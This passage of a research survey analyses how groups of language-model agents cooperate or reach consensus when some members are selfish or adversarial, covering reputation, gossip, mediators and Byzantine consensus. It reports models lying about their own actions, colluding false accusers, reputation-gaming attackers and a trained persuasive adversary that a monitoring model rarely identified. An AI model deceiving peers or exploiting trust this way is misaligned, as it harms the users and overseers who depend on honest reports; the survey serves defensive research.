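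Suppose a group of 64 agents contains only these two programs. With 32 collective agents, half the group cooperates in the first two rounds, everyone cooperates from the third to the nineteenth, and welfare is 92.5%. With 31, nobody cooperates after the first round, and welfare is 2.4%. If agents that always defect replace the 32 selfish agents, the collective agents keep cooperating but nobody else does, so welfare is 50%. The measured curves are less abrupt because real groups mix many programs, some of them more forgiving.

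Gemini's groups maintained good welfare in the public goods game even when every program was selfish. Its selfish programs are much more likely to cooperate in the first round, which gives the others something to respond to. But its collective programs are less cooperative than those of Claude and GPT, and this hurt them in the commons game. Gemini's groups of four did well in that game with any mixture of selfish and collective programs, but its groups of 64 reached only 50% of the possible welfare range even when every program was collective. Claude and GPT kept welfare high in all-collective groups of every size, but their groups with selfish majorities did worse as group size increased.

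The collective-risk game requires half the group to contribute. Claude's groups needed only about 40% collective programs to achieve high welfare, while GPT's needed 45% and Gemini's needed 50%. Welfare peaked near an even mixture because groups with more collective programs contributed more than the game required.

### Measured and predicted breaking points

The middle column of the table shows what follows from the payoffs if honest agents keep cooperating and the others always defect.

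| Game | Prediction from the payoffs | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt, fixed group of four | The first deceiver ends the hunt | The same, but honest agents also earned half of what hare guarantees |
| GovSim, one of four taking 25 tons | Lake empty in the fourth month if the others stay at 10 tons | 5.2 months on average for GPT-4.1-mini, over six behaviors |
| Public goods | Steady decline in total welfare | Sharp drop at about 60% selfish (Claude, GPT), none as severe for Gemini |
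| Collective risk, half must contribute | Disaster above 50% defectors | High welfare up to about 60% selfish (Claude), 55% (GPT) or 50% (Gemini) |
| Commons | Stock lost at one third defectors | No breaking point for Gemini in groups of four, but poor welfare in groups of 64 with no selfish programs |

The predictions sometimes underestimate and sometimes overestimate how many adversaries a group can withstand. Groups can withstand more selfish members than defectors because selfish members often contribute, as those running Claude did in the collective-risk game. But the payoffs in the public goods game have no sudden drop, so the drop in the measurements must come from programs that stop cooperating when too few others cooperate. The payoffs can set a limit on what a group could achieve against a given adversary, but how close the group gets to that limit depends on which model its honest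 members run. The same model can be the most robust in one game and the least robust in another.

None of these curves has a special point at one third. They also can't be used to find a Byzantine threshold, because the selfish programs weren't designed to do as much harm as possible.

### When selfishness spreads

The curves are for a fixed share of selfish agents, but users may copy others they see earning more. Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each with a model and an attitude. Over 2,000 generations, users tended to copy the choices of those who earned more, and occasionally changed their own at random. The table shows where the population settled.

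| Game | Collective users (groups of 4) | Welfare (groups of 4) | Collective users (groups of 64) | Welfare (groups of 64) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Collective risk | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Commons | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

In groups of 64, all three games ended near the level of universal defection, even though no one had attacked the populations. This includes the collective-risk game, which ended at 23%, because universal defection scores about 24% on that game's scale. The bottom of the scale is a group that falls one contributor short.

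Small groups do better partly by chance. If half the users are collective, about one in sixteen random groups of four will be entirely collective, while a random group of 64 practically never will be. All-collective groups can earn a lot, and other users then copy their members. Willis and colleagues also tested users who were four times more or four times less sensitive to differences in earnings, and welfare in groups of 64 never rose above 26%.

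A larger population can help, however, if the groups within it stay small. In the game of Huynh and colleagues, whoever contributes least to the pool always does better than the rest of the same group. Imitation therefore favored Qwen when the whole population was one group of six. At a 90% risk of catastrophe, these groups reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the models were picked at random. When 30 agents played in random groups of six, imitation favored Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents also compared themselves with members of other groups, including groups that Qwen had caused to fail.

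## Experiments with reputation, mediation and exclusion

In most of the experiments so far, a defector kept whatever it gained. But when agents interact in pairs, an agent that has been cheated can refuse to deal with the cheater again and warn others.

### Choosing a partner

*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) showed that selfish reinforcement learners can learn to cooperate if they choose whom to play with. Twenty agents play a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scores 4 and its partner 0. In each round, every agent sees what the others did in their latest game and picks a partner, who can't refuse.

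Agents paired at random all learned to defect. When agents could choose their partners, they first learned to pick recent cooperators and exploit them. From about the 5,000th training episode, they learned to defect against exploiters, and by about the 10,000th, mutual cooperation was the most common outcome. Most agents ended up playing tit-for-tat, copying their partner's previous move.

Fewer agents pick a defector here, and the ones it picks defect against it. It might try to manage its record by cooperating in every other game. Against tit-for-tat players, it would then earn 4 when its record looks good and 0 when it looks bad, averaging 2 instead of the 3 it would get from steady cooperation. Against agents that always cooperate, it would average 3.5. The group is therefore safe only if enough members retaliate.

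However, an agent that punishes a defector is less likely to be picked in the next round. The record shows that it defected but not why, so it looks like a defector itself. Agents that always cooperated avoided this problem and at one stage earned the most, although they depended on the retaliators for protection.

No agent could lie in this experiment, because the record was always accurate. Anastassacos and colleagues also didn't add any permanent defectors. The closest thing to a disturbance was the random exploration the agents needed to learn, and more of it made the final outcome less cooperative.

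### Keeping a reputation

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, each of 20 language-model agents keeps a written opinion of the others, with a score from −1 to 1. It updates the opinion after every encounter or piece of gossip, then decides whether to stay in contact. Some agents favor the common good and others their own gain. The table shows how often they cooperated at the end of each of three games, averaged over five runs.

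| What agents could use | Prisoner's Dilemma | Voluntary energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation and gossip | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputation only | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip only | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

Gossip added little once agents kept opinions based on their own dealings. It would probably matter more in a larger population, where agents often meet strangers. In the energy game, about 90% of the gossip was positive, so a similar group might be slow to spread warnings.

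The self-interested agents could all improve their reputations by behaving better, and they had a reason to. None was a committed defector or had instructions to lie. The results therefore show that reputation can change the behavior of agents that respond to incentives, but not how many adversarial agents a population can withstand.

An attacker can also earn a good reputation in order to misuse it. *MiniRep* (2026), which studies groups of agents that debate the answer to a question, describes a malicious agent that answers honestly until the others trust it and then supplies a wrong answer.

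Simple scores are easy to exploit in this way. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, tested a public score for traders that starts at 1 and changes after each trade:

$$\text{new score} = 0.9\times\text{old score} + 0.1\times\text{outcome}.$$

The outcome is 1 for a completed trade and 0 for cheating. A trader that cheats in every tenth trade can keep its score between about 0.85 and 0.94. A newcomer that cheats every time still has a score of 0.53 after six trades. In the simulated market, honest traders earned about 9% less with this score than with conversation alone.

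### Gossip and false reports

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied gossip in a game where agents have little other information to act on. In each round, a donor can pay 1 to give a recipient 5. No two agents meet twice, so the recipient can't return the favor. The recipient sends the whole group a message about what the donor did, in a tone that ranges from praise to harsh criticism. Agents alternate between the two roles, and later donors can refuse to give to anyone with a bad record.

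Suppose that all reports are true and that donors refuse anyone who has ever refused to give. Let c be the cost of giving, b the benefit to the recipient and γ the value an agent places on the next round relative to the current one. An agent that always gives, starting as a donor, can expect a total of

$$-c+\gamma b-\gamma^2c+\gamma^3b-\dots=\frac{\gamma b-c}{1-\gamma^2}.$$

An agent that refuses saves c now but receives nothing from then on. Giving is therefore worthwhile if γ is at least c/b, or 0.2 in this game. The language model DeepSeek-V3.1, in its reasoning mode, behaved much as the formula predicts. It never gave when γ was 0.1, gave 80% of the time when γ was 0.5 and always gave when γ was 0.99.

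The argument fails if everyone knows which round is last. Nobody has a reason to give in that round, so nobody has a reason to protect a reputation in the round before, and so on back to the start. When Zhu and colleagues announced that the game would end after 36 rounds, DeepSeek's reasoning mode stopped giving entirely, even when agents could gossip.

In the open-ended game, six of the eight models never gave without gossip, but all eight gave between 60% and 100% of the time with it. The researchers then tried three kinds of bad behavior.

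The first was a single agent, in a group of nine, that never gave and never reported on anyone. The others gave to it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. If they had all stopped giving after the first report, it would have gained very little, because roles alternate and it could collect at most one donation before its first refusal became public.

The second attack used two colluders who gave nothing, praised each other and falsely accused the other agents. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the colluders because the honest agents checked the gossip against their own experience. That comparison doesn't show how much the attack reduced the honest agents' earnings, since they could have earned more than the colluders but less than they would have in a group without colluders.

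The third change, which did the most damage, let every donor publish its own account of its actions, true or false. The table shows how often donors gave in Zhu and colleagues' experiment and how often their accounts were true.

| Model | Gave, without self-reports | Gave, with self-reports | Truthful self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (reasoning) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 97% |
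| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 (chat) | 94% | 73% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 90% |
| Kimi-K2 | 73% | 22% | 49% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 15% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 36% |

Cooperation collapsed completely with Qwen3 and almost completely with LLaMA 4 Maverick and Kimi-K2. If a donor says it gave and the recipient says it didn't, a third agent can't tell which is lying, like a lieutenant in the Byzantine generals problem who hears two versions of an order. In one example, Qwen3 refused to give in the first round and claimed it had given, reasoning that the others would be unsure which report to believe. Every agent could lie about its own actions, so this failure doesn't correspond to a particular fraction of adversarial agents.

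Agents sometimes sent false reports even when they had not been told to deceive. In one case, Qwen3 condemned a donor for refusing to give when the donor had given. A group that excludes members after a single report would punish members who were falsely accused, whether by mistake or through the deliberate false reports that Ye and Steinhardt observed.

### Handing the trade to a mediator

A mediator can make cheating impossible, so agents don't need to find out who cheats. Ng and Shen tested one in a market of 18 agents, all running DeepSeek-V3 and instructed to pursue only their own gain. Each agent makes one of three goods at a cost of 1 per unit and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two, so it has to trade. An agent that agrees to a swap can cheat by taking the other agent's goods and delivering nothing.

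The mediator is part of the simulation software. Before trading begins, the agents propose rules for it and vote on them. Either side of a trade can then delegate that trade to the mediator at no charge:

- If both sides delegate, the mediator carries out the trade under the agreed rules, and neither side can cheat.
- If only one side delegates, a separate rule applies, which may cancel the trade.
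- If neither side delegates, they trade directly and either can cheat.

Delegating costs an honest trader nothing, so a partner's refusal to delegate is a reason for suspicion.

Ng and Shen compared the mediator with six other mechanisms and with conversation alone. Agents could converse in every version. After round 50, they added four scripted agents that always cheat. They added four more after round 100 and another eight after round 150. The table shows the honest agents' average utility in each block of 50 rounds.

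| Mechanism | No cheats | 4 of 22 (18%) | 8 of 26 (31%) | 16 of 34 (47%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Choosing trading partners | 339 | 342 | 335 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Regulator that fines and suspends | 318 | 316 | 336 | 319 | 1,288 |
| Conversation alone | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |
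| Public reputation score | 283 | 306 | 259 | 256 | 1,105 |
| Complaints to a judge | 206 | 242 | 214 | 189 | 852 |
| Paying to punish | 189 | 175 | 161 | 160 | 685 |

Over the whole run, honest agents earned 29% more with the mediator than with conversation alone. They were already earning 13% more before any cheats arrived, so part of this advantage did not come from resisting attack. By the last 50 rounds, the gap had grown to 44%.

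The mediator's design comes from *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among language-model agents. According to Ng and Shen, contracts and mediation both worked well in that benchmark. In the market, however, contracts did worse than conversation alone. Agents had to propose, sign and fulfill each contract, and they completed 2,717 trades, compared with 12,563 when they could only talk.

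The scripted cheats were a weak threat. With conversation alone, honest agents' earnings fell by only 11% even when cheats made up 47% of the market. Agents remember who has cheated them and can trade with someone else. Ng and Shen also added the cheats to the market instead of converting existing members, so all 18 honest traders remained available. If 16 members of a market of 34 honest traders became cheats, the market would lose almost half of its honest traders.

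#### A smarter attack

Ng and Shen then replaced the scripted cheats with language-model attackers and tried six versions of the attackers' instructions. Under the most effective version, the attackers sowed distrust between honest partners by mentioning real, checkable trades and adding claims about the traders' motives that no one could verify. They also sent attractive offers that wasted the honest agents' time and goods.

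In the first 50 rounds of this attack, trades between honest agents fell from 1,912 to 1,367. The honest agents' total utility over the whole run was 1,350, or 13.3% less than with the scripted cheats. The mediator could still guarantee any trade that both sides delegated, but it couldn't make suspicious agents trade.

Ng and Shen conclude that attackers can weaken the mediated market but not destroy it. The evidence is limited because they ran each version only once. The first set of attack instructions raised honest agents' utility by 14%, so chance may account for some of the 13.3% loss. They also didn't test the same attack on the market without a mediator, although their own definition of robustness calls for that comparison. They count the market as surviving if honest agents' utility stays positive, which is a weak test because an agent that stops producing and trading earns zero.

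#### Trusting the mediator

These results assume that the mediator follows its rules and that nobody can take control of it. Agents delegated 58% of their trades in the run with scripted cheats, so a corrupt mediator could have stolen from most of the market. The attackers also arrived after the vote on the mediator's rules. If they had voted, they might have chosen rules that favored them.

The agents might not have been able to replace a trusted mediator by exchanging messages among themselves. The general guarantee that private messages alone can replace a mediator covers at most 11 malicious agents out of 34, and this market had 16.

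A mediator must also control whatever the agents might misuse. It can hold two traders' goods until both have delivered, but on a shared lake it would have to control the boats. Otherwise, a fisher who wanted to empty the lake could decline to delegate to it.

### Paying to punish

In experiments with people, cooperation often improves when group members can pay to punish free riders. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested this with groups of four agents, using six sizes of the language model Qwen 2.5. In each of ten rounds, an agent divides 20 tokens between itself and a common pot, and each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every member. In one version, agents can then pay 1 token to deduct 3 from another member.

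At every model size, final-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it, whereas in the human experiments they were about 12 tokens higher. One reason may be that the agents often punished the wrong members. At three of the six sizes, those that contributed more received more punishment, and only the largest model clearly targeted low contributors. These are small, older models, so stronger ones might choose their targets better.

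Other experiments suggest that language-model agents rarely choose to punish one another. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let seven agents choose in each round between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and a group without either option. Agents running Llama-3.3-70B nearly always joined the first group and contributed 18.7 of their 20 tokens on average, but they gave out about 17 rewards for every punishment. Agents running o1-mini, a reasoning model, joined that group only 28% of the time and contributed 5.4 tokens. In *Internal vs. External* (2026), agents discussed what rules their group should adopt. In 30 runs, they never proposed that members pay to punish one another, and preferred penalties imposed by an administrator.

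Punishment also came last in Ng and Shen's market. They blame free riding, with each agent leaving others to pay for punishing cheats. But if nobody had punished anyone, the market should have done about as well as with conversation alone, and honest agents earned 41% less in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats had arrived. Perhaps they punished one another or traded less for fear of punishment, though one run isn't enough to tell.

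### How far researchers tested each mechanism

The table gives the largest adversarial fraction that each study deliberately introduced. For the market, the change in earnings is from the first 50 rounds to the last 50 unless stated otherwise.

| Mechanism | Study | Adversaries | Adversarial fraction | Result for honest agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner selection | Anastassacos and colleagues | None | 0% | Cooperation emerged |
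| Partner selection | Ng and Shen | 16 scripted cheats among 34 | 47% | Earned 1% less |
| Reputation | *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* | None | 0% | 85% to 98% cooperation |
| Reputation | Ng and Shen | 16 scripted cheats among 34 | 47% | Earned 10% less |
| Gossip | Zhu and colleagues | 1 permanent defector among 9 | 11% | Gradually stopped giving to the defector |
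| Gossip | Zhu and colleagues | 2 colluding liars | 22% if the group had 9 members | Earned more than the liars with most models |
| Mediation | Ng and Shen | 16 scripted cheats among 34 | 47% | Earned 13% more |
| Mediation | Ng and Shen | 16 language-model attackers among 34 | 47% | Earned 13% less over the whole run than with scripted cheats |
| Costly punishment | Teo | None | 0% | Contributed less than without punishment |
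| Costly punishment | Ng and Shen | 16 scripted cheats among 34 | 47% | Earned 15% less |

None of these studies increased the number of adversaries until a working mechanism failed, so none of the percentages is a tolerance threshold. The mediator and partner selection still worked at 47%, well above the classical limit of one third, but their task was easier than that of an agreement protocol. An honest trader needs only a few reliable partners, and traders don't have to agree about whom to trust.

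Cooperation collapsed most clearly when Zhu and colleagues let donors report on themselves, even though there were no planted adversaries. Under the same rules and payoffs, agents running one model always gave, while agents running another never did.

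## Experiments in which language-model agents must agree on an answer

Groups of language-model agents often fail to agree even when the agents don't care which answer they settle on and so have no reason to undermine the group.

### Agreeing on a number

In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, each honest agent starts with a random whole number from 0 to 50, and the group has 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. In each round, every agent sends the others a number with a short justification, then votes on whether to stop. The game ends when two thirds of all agents vote to stop. The group succeeds if all honest agents then hold the same number and at least one of them started with it.

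If every agent is honest, a simple program can win this game, for example by having each agent adopt the lowest number it sees in the first round. But in 600 runs without adversaries, the language-model groups succeeded only 41.6% of the time. Groups running Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% of their runs, compared with 15.8% for the smaller Qwen3-8B. The success rate also fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen.

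As in the stag hunt, suspicion alone made the agents do worse. Some prompts warned that Byzantine agents might be present, although none were. With Qwen3-14B, this warning lowered the success rate from 75.4% to 59.1% and roughly doubled the time the agents took to converge.

The researchers then added one to four Byzantine agents to a group of eight honest ones running Qwen3-14B. The Byzantine agents could lie but could not tell different agents different things. Even one sharply reduced the success rate. The honest agents rarely settled on a bad number, and usually ran out of time before agreeing, which is a failure of liveness.

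The Byzantine agents couldn't have caused this by withholding their votes, because the eight honest agents always had enough votes to stop the game.

| Byzantine agents | Group size | Votes needed to stop | Honest agents that can hesitate without blocking the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | 11 | 8 | 0 |
| 4 | 12 | 8 | 0 |

The Byzantine agents must therefore have kept the honest ones from converging or from noticing that they had converged. An honest agent that sees eight matching numbers and a different ninth can't tell whether the ninth comes from a Byzantine agent or from an honest agent that hasn't switched yet. With three or four Byzantine agents, a single honest agent that hesitates for this reason keeps the game going.

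The prompts may have made the problem worse. Honest agents read that *all* agents had to propose the same number to win, which a Byzantine agent can prevent forever. They also read that some agents might never agree, "and that's okay". Byzantine agents were advised to vote to continue, so the experiment is a weak test of attacks that try to end the game while the honest agents still disagree. It also covers only one adversarial strategy and two models from the same family, with 25 runs per setting.

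Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents using a small model, Llama 3.2 3B. The group succeeded if all honest agents held the same number after the last round; there was no vote. Some of the Byzantine agents pushed the numbers up and others pushed them down. Under the classical limit, 15 honest agents can reach agreement despite up to seven Byzantine ones. In one set of tests, the groups succeeded in 70% of runs with no adversaries, 10% with two and 30% with four. These figures are rough, since each comes from ten runs. With six adversaries, no group succeeded, whether it had 10, 20 or 30 rounds.

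Anand and Pappas then used software to remove the highest and lowest numbers before the agents saw them, taking as many from each end as there were adversaries. The success rate rose to about 100% and stayed there even with more than seven adversaries. However, these adversaries didn't know about the filter, and they pushed toward the extremes, which it removes. An adversary that proposed numbers within the honest range could get past it.

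Even without an attack, removing the six highest and six lowest numbers raised the success rate of a group of 15 honest agents from 60% to 100%. The three remaining numbers are probably close together, so the agents have much less to disagree about. Part of the filter's benefit therefore comes from simplifying the task rather than from stopping adversaries.

Proofs about such filters also assume that honest agents average the numbers they keep. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) tested eight small open models on a related task, in which an agent hears another agent's estimate of the probability that a claim is true and then revises its own. The models often broke the averaging rule and sometimes moved away from the other agent's estimate.

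Small biases in these revisions can add up. If each exchange raises the average probability by one percentage point, a population that starts at 30% reaches certainty after 70 exchanges, whether or not the claim is true. Dhayalkar simulated populations of up to 10,000 agents using the measured behavior. With four of the eight models, the simulated populations became confident in false claims without any adversary, and network connectivity made almost no difference.

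### Six malicious agents in seven

Groups can do much better when the question has a right answer that agents can check. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, report that their voting method works even if six of seven agents are malicious, an adversarial fraction of 86%. The method weights answers by confidence:

1. Each agent answers the question and receives a confidence score between 0 and 1.
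2. Each agent adopts the answer of a neighbor with a higher score, if it has one.
3. The group chooses the answer whose supporters have the highest average confidence. The number of supporters only breaks ties.

If six agents first answer 40, each with a confidence of 0.3, and a seventh answers 35 with a confidence of 0.9, the group chooses 35.

The scores come either from asking the model how confident it is, which is simpler, or from training a small classifier to read the model's internal activations and predict whether its answer is right. With the classifier, the group chose the right answer to every question on every network that Zheng and colleagues tried. All seven agents also ended up with the right answer individually when each received messages from all the others, but only three did when they were connected in a chain.

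But the six "malicious" agents were honest in this report's terms. They tried to answer correctly, using a weaker model than the seventh agent's, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo instead of GPT-4o mini.

Each task also had only ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because the stronger model tended to answer them correctly and the weaker one incorrectly. In the classifier tests, exactly one of the seven agents started with the correct answer, so the method only had to identify that agent.

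The selection worked less well in the tests with self-reported confidence. On the fully connected network, 70% of the first answers to the math questions were right. On average, 4.9 of the seven agents were therefore right at the start, including at least 3.9 of the six "malicious" ones. The method did much worse on questions that sound risky but are harmless, such as a request for Minnie Mouse's home address. Most first answers to these were wrong, and the group chose correctly only 20% to 40% of the time, depending on the network.

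The method's biggest weakness is that it relies on honest confidence scores. Suppose six honest agents answer 35 with confidence 0.9, while one liar answers 40 and claims confidence 1. All the liar's neighbors adopt 40. A method that can withstand six weak agents with honest scores may fail against a single agent that lies about its score. The classifier would prevent this only if the defender could read the internal activations of the attacker's model, which a real attacker is unlikely to allow.

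Even if a group really could withstand six liars in seven agents, that wouldn't contradict the one-third theorem, because the theorem has to cover inputs that nobody else can check, such as what a general saw from his own hill. Suppose six agents claim that 8,633 is prime and one says it equals 89 × 97. Anyone can multiply the two numbers and see that the one agent is right, however many disagree. For questions like this, the number of liars a group can withstand depends mainly on how well its honest members can check answers.

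### Scoring answers instead of trusting them

Lee and colleagues tested confidence-weighted voting against an agent that lies about its confidence. Each group had one adversary, four agents running a strong model and two running a weaker one. The adversary sent an answer to a different question and claimed full confidence in it. On 30 commonsense questions, with every agent connected to every other, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% across all seven agents, and from about 81% to 17% among the six honest ones.

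The fully connected network was the worst of the three networks here, although it was among the best at spreading the right answer in the tests by Zheng and colleagues. Average accuracy fell only to 37.1% on a network with fewer links. If every agent copies the most confident agent it is connected to, a fully connected network spreads that agent's answer to everyone at once, whether it is right or wrong.

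In the alternative that Lee and colleagues propose, Self-Anchored Consensus, agents ignore what others claim about their own confidence. After giving a first answer, each agent repeats three steps for six rounds:

1. *Score.* It solves the problem independently, then rates its own answer and each neighbor's answer from 0 to 1.
2. *Filter.* Among the answers it rates below its own, it discards the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
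3. *Refine.* It reconsiders its answer in light of the remaining answers and their scores, and may keep the one it has.

Suppose an agent scores its own answer 0.7 and its neighbors' answers 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. With F = 3, it discards the three lowest-scoring answers and considers the others. The filter resembles W-MSR but trims only the low end. W-MSR also discards unusually high numbers because they may be lies, but here an unusually high score is a reason to consider an answer.

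On the commonsense questions, average accuracy was 69.5% both before and after the discussion. The table shows how the accuracy of the strong honest agents changed on this and other tests, all run with fully connected groups of seven agents.

| Questions | Strong model | Adversaries | Confidence-weighted voting | Self-Anchored Consensus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense (30 questions) | GPT-5 | 1 | 85% → 17% | 83% → 82% |
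| MATH (100 questions) | GPT-4o mini | 1 | 81% → 50% | 81% → 78% |
| MATH-500 | Qwen3-4B | 1 | 68% → 47% | 68% → 72% |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 1 | 78% → 0% | 74% → 67% |
| HMMT-25 | GPT-5.6-sol | 3 | 100% → 10% | 100% → 93% |

In the last row, 43% of the agents were adversarial, well above one third, and the honest agents still answered 93% of the questions correctly. But they had answered all of them correctly before the discussion, so they would have done better without it. In four of the five tests, the strong agents were slightly less accurate after the discussion than before. The weaker agents gained more from it. On the 100 MATH questions, for example, their accuracy rose from 26% to 34%.

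The procedure also requires 91 calls to a language model per question for a group of seven, compared with seven calls if each agent answers once without talking to the others.

If the network is robust enough and no agent has more than F unreliable neighbors, each agent keeps only answers that it scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The value of this guarantee depends on how accurately the agent scores answers. An overconfident agent may give the right answer a low score and discard it, and a convincing wrong answer may get a high score. Scoring was easier in these tests than it might otherwise be, because the adversary's answers belonged to different questions.

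### An adversary that argues well

In *Persuasion from Within*, Ju, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested both methods against an adversary trained to persuade. The adversary joined three honest agents running Qwen3.5-9B in a debate over multiple-choice questions. One adversary among four agents is within the classical limit. The table shows how often the honest agents' final answers were right.

| Defense | No attack | Under attack |
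|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 25.4% |
| Confidence-weighted voting | 67.9% | 32.3% |
| Self-Anchored Consensus | 68.3% | 36.8% |
| W-MSR filter | 68.4% | 46.1% |
| Adversarial training | 71.3% | 68.8% |

Self-Anchored Consensus almost completely protected agents from off-topic answers, but it recovered only about a quarter of the accuracy lost to a persuasive adversary. An agent that finds a false argument convincing will probably also give it a high score.

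Adversarial training worked much better. Ju and colleagues trained the honest agents on recorded attacks, rewarding them for keeping the answers they had given when nobody was attacking. The trained agents also resisted an adversary that other researchers had developed, with an accuracy of 68.1% compared with 42.8% for untrained agents. Training agents to stick to their answers could make them ignore good arguments, but there was no sign of this in their accuracy without an attack. However, Ju and colleagues did not retrain their adversary against the trained agents, so a new attack might do more damage than these figures suggest.

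Excluding the adversary would be difficult because it is hard to identify. A separate language model that read the transcripts picked out the trained adversary in only 13% of the debates.

Ju and colleagues also trained an adversary for a number game in which three honest agents had to meet at the same position on a line from 0 to 20. The adversary cut their success rate from 45.8% to 14.0%. Self-Anchored Consensus lowered the rate to 25.1% even without an attack, probably because no position is better than another, so the agents had no basis for their scores. When all the agents were honest, confidence-weighted voting raised the rate from 45.8% to 71.5%, perhaps because a confident agent gives the others someone to follow. Under attack, the success rate with confidence-weighted voting was 13.8%, no better than with no defense.

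### How the team is organized

In the debates, every agent answered the same question. Many working teams instead split a task into parts, so the damage a faulty agent does also depends on who receives its work and whether anyone can compare that work with something else.

In an early study, *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) put one faulty agent into each of six existing systems of two to five agents. They used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. In some runs they rewrote the faulty agent's instructions so that it made subtle mistakes, and in others they inserted errors into its messages.

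The systems had three structures. Linear teams passed work along a chain, members of flat teams talked as equals, and hierarchical teams had a higher-level agent that received work from several others. Performance fell by 23.7 points out of 100 in linear teams, 10.5 in flat teams and 5.5 in hierarchical ones. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical teams to the higher-level agent, which sees several versions of the same answer and can notice when one is wrong.

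The adversarial fraction doesn't explain this ranking. The linear teams had three or five members, so 33% or 20% of each team was faulty, while one of the flat teams had only two members, so half of it was faulty. The choice of tasks may explain part of the ranking. One of the two linear systems and one of the two flat systems ran only on coding, where errors caused the largest loss (22.6 points, compared with 4.7 for translation). Both hierarchical systems ran on all four tasks. The hierarchical teams' loss is also uncertain, because the paper's conclusion gives it as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of introducing errors.

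Huang and colleagues found that checking agents' work could repair most of the damage caused by a corrupted agent. In a linear coding team of three, rewriting one agent's instructions cut the share of programs that worked from 76.2% to 43.3%. The researchers then told every agent to challenge work that looked wrong and added an inspector that reviewed and corrected all messages. This raised the share to 75.0%, recovering 96.4% of the loss. However, the inspector was always honest, and an adversary in that position could alter every message.

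A later and much larger study, *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), found a very different ranking. It tested teams on 100 tasks, including web navigation and software engineering, while messages between agents were lost, delayed or corrupted. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, linear teams 3.3% and hierarchical teams 3.2%.

The results differ partly because the two studies use the same names for different designs. The flat team of Zhou and colleagues is a linear team with one extra link, which carries a worker's evidence directly to the agent that makes the final decision. Nearly all of the flat team's advantage came from cases where the ordinary route for that evidence failed but the extra link still delivered an intact copy. When messages failed at earlier stages, the structures differed by less than 0.7 percentage points. The hierarchical team had one supervisor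 and one worker, so the supervisor, unlike the higher-level agents in the older study, had no second version to compare.

None of the agents in these teams were malicious. A second route for the same evidence would offer much less protection against an adversary, because a dishonest worker could send the same false evidence along both. To catch it, the decision-maker would need evidence from a different worker or some way to check the evidence itself.

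The damage an adversary does also depends on its position. In the number game of Ju and colleagues, the trained adversary did the most damage when it could talk to all the honest agents and less when it could talk to only two. It had no effect at the end of a chain, where only one agent heard it.

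## Experiments with committed minorities that try to change a convention

In the number games, adversaries did most of their damage by keeping honest agents from agreeing. A committed minority can instead succeed by getting the whole group to agree on the minority's choice. The group then loses its original *convention*. *The Emergence of Consensus* (Baronchelli, 2017) describes a convention as a customary and expected pattern of behavior that enforces itself. Driving on the right is an example. Nobody gains by abandoning a convention alone, so an ordinary defector has no reason to attack one. Committed agents attack it anyway because they ignore their own losses.

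### The naming game

Researchers usually study this in the *naming game*, where agents settle on a name for something without anyone in charge. In the version that Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, analyzed, there are two names and each agent keeps a list of one or both. Each step works as follows:

1. Chance picks a speaker and a listener.
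2. The speaker says a name from its list, picking at random if it has two.
3. If the listener already has that name, both agents delete the other one.
4. If not, the listener adds the name to its list.

Suppose everyone uses the old name except for some committed agents, which always say the new name and never change their lists. An ordinary agent that hears the new name adds it to its list, then keeps only whichever of the two names it hears next. When committed agents are rare, most agents with both names soon hear the old one, so the new name spreads little. But agents with both names say the new one half the time, and once there are enough of them, their use of it leads still more agents to adopt it.

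For a very large population in which anyone can meet anyone, Xie and colleagues put the tipping point at 9.79% committed agents. In their equations, when 5% are committed, the new name stops spreading while about 89% of the population still have only the old one. That share falls to 65% just below the tipping point, and just above it the entire population switches to the new name.

As in Nakajima and Masuda's imitation models, committed agents in a finite population always convert everyone to their convention eventually, but below the tipping point the time this takes grows exponentially with population size. Above the tipping point, it grows only logarithmically in the naming game.

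### Tipping points in groups of people

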